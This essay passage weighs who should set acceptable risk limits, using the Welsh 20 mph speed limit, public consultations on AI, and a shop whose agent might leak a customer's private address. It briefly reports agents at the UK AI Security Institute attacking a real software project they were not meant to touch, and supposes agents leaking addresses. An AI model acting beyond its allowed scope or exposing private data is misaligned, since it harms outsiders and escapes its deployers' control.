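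A cost-benefit analyst can approve a higher speed limit if drivers gain more than a child on foot loses. Under Hansson's rule, the child must also benefit overall, so the authority might have to build her a safe crossing first. Whoever creates a risk must also justify it. Even when someone's right not to be exposed to risk is overridden, duties remain, such as telling people about the risk, continuing to reduce it and compensating anyone it harms.

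The shop's owner could argue that the woman gains as well, because agents make goods cheaper and she shops online like everybody else. That depends on how much he counts as part of the system. If he counts the whole economy, almost everyone gains and almost any risk is acceptable, whereas if he counts only one shop and one parcel, she gains nothing and has a veto again. Somebody has to judge where the boundary lies, but even a wide one doesn't help the owner much here, because a disclosed address is a nuisance to most customers and could get her killed. She would need extra protection, such as a hidden address, before the system worked to her advantage.

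### Before and after the crash

Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, hold that a policy is wrong if someone could reasonably reject the principles that allow it. They compare people's complaints one at a time, so a million small complaints don't together outweigh one large one. They disagree about whether to judge a risky policy by each person's prior chance of being harmed or by the losses of the people it actually harms.

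A change to the speed limit in Wales shows how much this matters. The Welsh Government's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Restricted Roads (20 mph Speed Limit) (Wales) Order* (2022) estimated that cutting the default limit in built-up areas from 30 to 20 mph would add just over a minute a day to each person's travel and prevent an average of nine deaths a year. Wales has about 3.1 million people, so keeping the limit at 30 would give each of them an added yearly risk of death of about 1 in 340,000 in exchange for saving about six hours a year.

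Before any crash happens, an average resident has little reason to object to a 30 mph limit. Using the US government's values, avoiding that risk of death is worth about $42 a year, while six hours of the resident's time are worth about $130. Even with injuries counted, the Welsh assessment valued the safety gain at £1.4 billion over 30 years and the lost time at £6.4 billion.

If we judge the choice afterwards, nine people a year lose the rest of their lives so that others can save a few hours each. No driver's complaint about a delay is nearly as strong as theirs, so this reasoning favours the 20 mph limit. But it also favours 10 mph over 20, and then walking pace over 10, as long as each step saves a life and delays everyone else only a little. Following it would restrict ordinary driving almost as severely as a veto would.

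Some contractualists, including Johann Frick, therefore judge a policy by each person's chance of being harmed, as estimated beforehand. That estimate depends on how much is known about who will be harmed. Suppose a planner discovered that all nine deaths would happen on one street with 900 residents. Each resident would face a 1 in 100 chance of death every year, a hundred times the British ceiling for members of the public. The residents could reasonably reject the 30 mph limit, although the discovery would not change the number of deaths.

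### Voters and experts

People can disagree in good faith about how to apply any of these tests, which is the main argument for letting an elected body decide. Adults have an equal say in choosing its members and can vote them out, which they can't do to the shop's owner. Those who lose a vote can campaign to reverse the decision.

Elections still leave out many of the people at risk. Young children and people not yet born can't vote. People in other countries can't vote where an agent's deployer lives, though the agent can email them as easily as it emails the deployer's neighbors. A small group, such as people in hiding, may be outvoted every time. A ceiling on individual risk protects such a group better than a vote does, but only while the legislature keeps it.

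Experts can estimate how many people a speed limit will kill, but they can't determine from that number whether preventing the deaths justifies a minute's delay. The officials and consultants behind the Welsh assessment therefore gave the result with and without the value of lost time, so that ministers could decide how much the time mattered. The policy would lose about £4.5 billion over 30 years if lost time was counted, and gain £1.9 billion if it wasn't. Giving both results made the value judgement visible. However, leaving time out treats everyone's lost minutes as worthless, and the draft guidance that called for separate figures came from the government that wanted the policy.

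### Wales lowers its speed limit

The Labour Party promised the 20 mph limit in its manifesto for the 2021 election to the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, according to Honest John's *Wales in 20mph speed limit U-turn* (2024). A few months earlier, 81 percent of people in a representative survey of 1,000 had supported the idea. An online consultation that summer drew 6,018 responses, and 53 percent of them opposed it, though 22 of the 25 organisations that sent detailed comments broadly approved. Officials also arranged a focus group of children and young people. The Senedd approved the change by 39 votes to 15 in July 2022, according to *The Restricted Roads (20 mph Speed Limit) (Wales) Order 2022*, a page by 20's Plenty for Us, which campaigns for such limits.

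The new 20 mph limit took effect in Wales on September 17, 2023, on roads with street lamps no more than 200 yards apart, unless the local council made an exception. The share of Welsh roads with a 20 mph limit rose from 2 to 37 percent. According to Highways Magazine, Mark Drakeford, then first minister, said that people would spend a minute longer on a journey and save ten lives a year, which didn't seem "an unfair bargain".

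A petition on the Senedd's website, *We want the Welsh Government to rescind and remove the disastrous 20mph law*, collected 469,571 signatures, more than any earlier petition there. It told ministers, "We are your boss!" and complained that they had produced no convincing evidence.

In March 2024 a new first minister appointed Ken Skates as transport secretary. Skates promised to listen to citizens, bus drivers, the emergency services, young people and others, according to Local Government Lawyer. More than 7,000 people responded, Cwmbran Life reported. That July the government published new guidance to help councils restore 30 mph limits, mostly on main roads. The original change had cost about £34 million, and Nation.Cymru reported that the revisions could cost up to £5 million more.

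Councils used the guidance differently. Wrexham restored 30 mph limits on 52 sections of road (Clark, 2026, *Declining compliance with 20mph limits in Wales*). Ceredigion and Denbighshire consulted their residents and kept every default 20 mph limit (Huseyin, 2025, *Two Welsh counties decide to retain all default 20mph limits after review*).

Transport for Wales' *Default 20mph speed limit on restricted roads* (2025) found that on the main roads it monitored, average speeds fell from 28.7 to 24.9 mph and the 85th-percentile speed fell from 32.9 to 29.5 mph. Setting the limit by rounding the 85th-percentile speed to the nearest 5 mph would have given 35 mph before the change and 30 mph after it, rather than 20 mph. The report also timed 60 journeys, covering 15 routes in both directions in the morning and evening. Of these, 57 took longer than before, 44 of them by no more than two minutes.

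**Casualties.** Senedd Research's *What impact has 20mph had on road safety in Wales?* (2026) compared Wales with England and Scotland, where local authorities choose which roads have a 20 mph limit. These are the changes on 20 and 30 mph roads together between mid-2023 and the end of 2024, using averages over four quarters:

| | Collisions | All casualties | Killed or seriously injured |
|---|---|---|---|
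| Wales | −22.5% | −23.8% | −11.0% |
| England | −4.7% | −5.2% | +0.3% |
| Scotland | +1.5% | +3.1% | +8.0% |

One Welsh police force began classifying more injuries as serious in 2023. Adjusted for this change, the Welsh fall in deaths and serious injuries was 17.4 percent. Casualties on other Welsh roads rose slightly, so better driving across Wales is unlikely to explain the fall.

The fall hasn't been steady. Police recorded 2 percent more collisions on these roads in 2025 than in 2024, though still 22 percent fewer than in 2022, according to the Welsh Government's annual statistics. Casualties in April to June 2026 were 35 percent below the same months of 2023, according to its latest quarterly figures, *Road collisions and casualties continue to fall*. Drivers and passengers have also benefited, with about 400 fewer killed or injured on these roads in 2024–25 than in 2022–23, according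 to Nation.Cymru's *Biggest fall in road casualties among drivers and passengers after Wales's 20mph switch* (2026).

The OSR, Britain's statistics regulator, recommends comparing the three years before the change with the three years after it, and warns against very confident claims about cause. There are no official figures for how much traffic uses roads with each limit. The forecast of nine fewer deaths a year is especially hard to check because about 90 people a year die on all Welsh roads, and chance alone can easily change that total by ten. Even so, a fall several times as large as England's is good evidence that the new limit prevented many injuries.

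### What the votes settled

The Senedd's votes settled the legal speed limit and gave opponents a regular way to challenge it. A motion to scrap the 20mph limit lost by 37 votes to 14 in September 2024, according to the North Wales Chronicle. Labour then lost power in the May 2026 election, and commentators often named the speed limit as one reason. The new Plaid Cymru-led government kept the limit. Bro Radio's *Senedd Members reject Reform bid to scrap 20mph speed limits* reported that another motion to repeal it failed that autumn, by 51 votes to 37.

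The revisions also settled many arguments about particular roads, at some cost. On the island of Ynys Môn, the council replaced nearly 700 signs for the new limit, then considered 25 proposals to restore 30 mph and approved 22. Asking residents about those roads before changing the signs might have avoided some of that cost.

The votes didn't settle whether preventing the injuries is worth an extra minute of travel. An opponent could accept every casualty figure and still prefer 30 mph. The manifesto didn't secure lasting public support either. Davies (2026), a Labour politician who defends the policy in *20mph and all that*, recalls that it was fairly popular in 2021. He blames its later unpopularity on a botched launch, poor explanation and "virtually no Senedd scrutiny", since ministers made the change by regulation. He thinks his party then stopped defending the limit just as the casualty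 figures began to support it.

The survey, the consultation and the petition gave ministers three different pictures of public opinion. The survey gave people who barely cared the same weight as everyone else, while the petition counted only those who objected enough to sign. Neither could record the views of the people the lower limit would save, because nobody knows who they are. A drive that takes two minutes longer annoys someone every morning, but a pedestrian who isn't hit doesn't know that the limit protected her. A shop that relied on complaints to set its agent's permissions would have the same problem, because it would hear from customers who had to log in but not from a woman whose address it had kept secret.

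### Asking the public about AI

Organisations have consulted the public about AI several times, but rarely about how much harm to accept. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot's behaviour. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results, and later added one principle from the exercise, about respect for disabled people, to the rules it used to train its Claude 3 models. The public changed a product slightly, but the company chose the question and decided which answers to use.

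In early 2024 the Belgian government, which then held the presidency of the EU's Council, brought together 60 randomly chosen residents to discuss AI over three weekends. A citizens' assembly like this gives people time to hear evidence and question experts, unlike a petition or an online form. But negotiators had already agreed the main terms of the EU's AI Act in December 2023, so the panel's advice came too late to shape them.

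Schuett and colleagues surveyed experts about thresholds and also held a public consultation between August and October 2024. Participants in both generally agreed that outsiders should be able to check whether a company has crossed a threshold, and that the company should publicly disclose when it has. Some doubted that thresholds were a suitable tool at all. The researchers offered these findings as evidence for policymakers, so no company or government had to act on them or explain why it hadn't.

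Consultation is an ordinary part of managing risk in other fields, and Ziosi and colleagues note that most risk-management standards call for it throughout the process. They left it out of their own list of open problems to keep the list manageable. A consultation has more influence when the decision-maker must respond to it before deciding. Britain's consultation on self-driving cars came closer to this, because ministers held it before finalising the principles that Parliament must approve.

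### Five working conditions

The arguments about risk support five conditions for anyone who sets a limit on harm to others. Whoever sets the limit should publish the reasons for it, because people can't reasonably accept or reject a policy nobody has explained to them. The people at risk should have a voice, since they know things about their situation that a planner may miss. They should have redress when something goes wrong, even if the risk was justified, as Hansson's right requires. The limit should have a review date, because estimates can be wrong and models change. And whoever sets the limit should not profit from a lax one.

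Wales met most of these conditions, while the shop meets almost none:

| Condition | Wales's speed limit | The shop today | What the shop could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published reasons | Ministers published an assessment that included an unfavourable result | The limits are on a private settings page | Publish its limits and error rates |
| A voice for people at risk | Survey, consultation, focus groups and votes | None | Ask customers and a domestic violence charity |
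| Redress | Crash victims can claim from a driver's insurer | Customers can complain, but a gift recipient may never learn of a leak | Tell people about leaks and accept complaints from people without accounts |
| Review date | Regular monitoring, with a final evaluation due in 2029 | None | Review the limits every year and after each model change |
| A decider who doesn't profit | Ministers gain no money from faster traffic, though they may gain votes | The owner keeps the savings | Let an outside body set the limit on disclosures |

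Large companies can meet some of the conditions more easily. Anthropic published the experiment behind Claude Code's auto mode, so outsiders can dispute its reasons. But Anthropic chose the standard for a product it sells, and third parties whose data an agent might leak had no say.

A small shop can't hold a citizens' assembly about its refund agent, and thousands of separate consultations would waste everyone's time. A public body could instead set one limit on serious harm to outsiders and apply it to every shop. A limit on how often agents may expose a private address needn't change with the model, because the harm to the person is the same whichever model causes it. The usual objection that governments are too slow therefore has less force here. Wales took more than two years to go from consultation to a new speed limit, and developers would have replaced their models several times in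 that period, but the limit on harm could have stayed the same. Each shop can then choose its own safeguards and change them as often as it likes.

### When deployers should be free to choose

A programmer who lets an agent reorganise her own backed-up files exposes nobody else to harm. She knows what the files are worth, she saves the time, and she bears the loss if the agent ruins an afternoon's work. None of the arguments above justifies an official in overruling her. Consent is enough to make the choice legitimate here because only one person has to give it.

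Letting users set their own limits also has practical advantages. People differ in how much risk they like to take, and a single public limit would be too strict for some and too loose for others. When thousands of users choose different settings, they find out which ones work, and a cautious user can wait for the results. Requiring a small business to consult others or seek approval would cost it far more than a few wrong refunds.

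This argument depends on users knowing what they have agreed to, and a click on a permission prompt doesn't show that they do. The developer should at least tell users how often the agent makes serious mistakes and offer a safe default for those who never open the settings. Employees may have little choice about an agent their employer installs, so the employer's consent shouldn't count as theirs.

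The harm must also fall only on the person who consented. If the programmer's laptop holds a copy of a customer database, or her agent can send email, her decision affects people who never agreed to it. She may not intend the agent to contact anyone, but the UK AI Security Institute did not intend its agents to attack a real software project either, and they had internet access and did so. A deployer's freedom to set her own risk threshold should therefore depend on what the agent can reach, regardless of its task.
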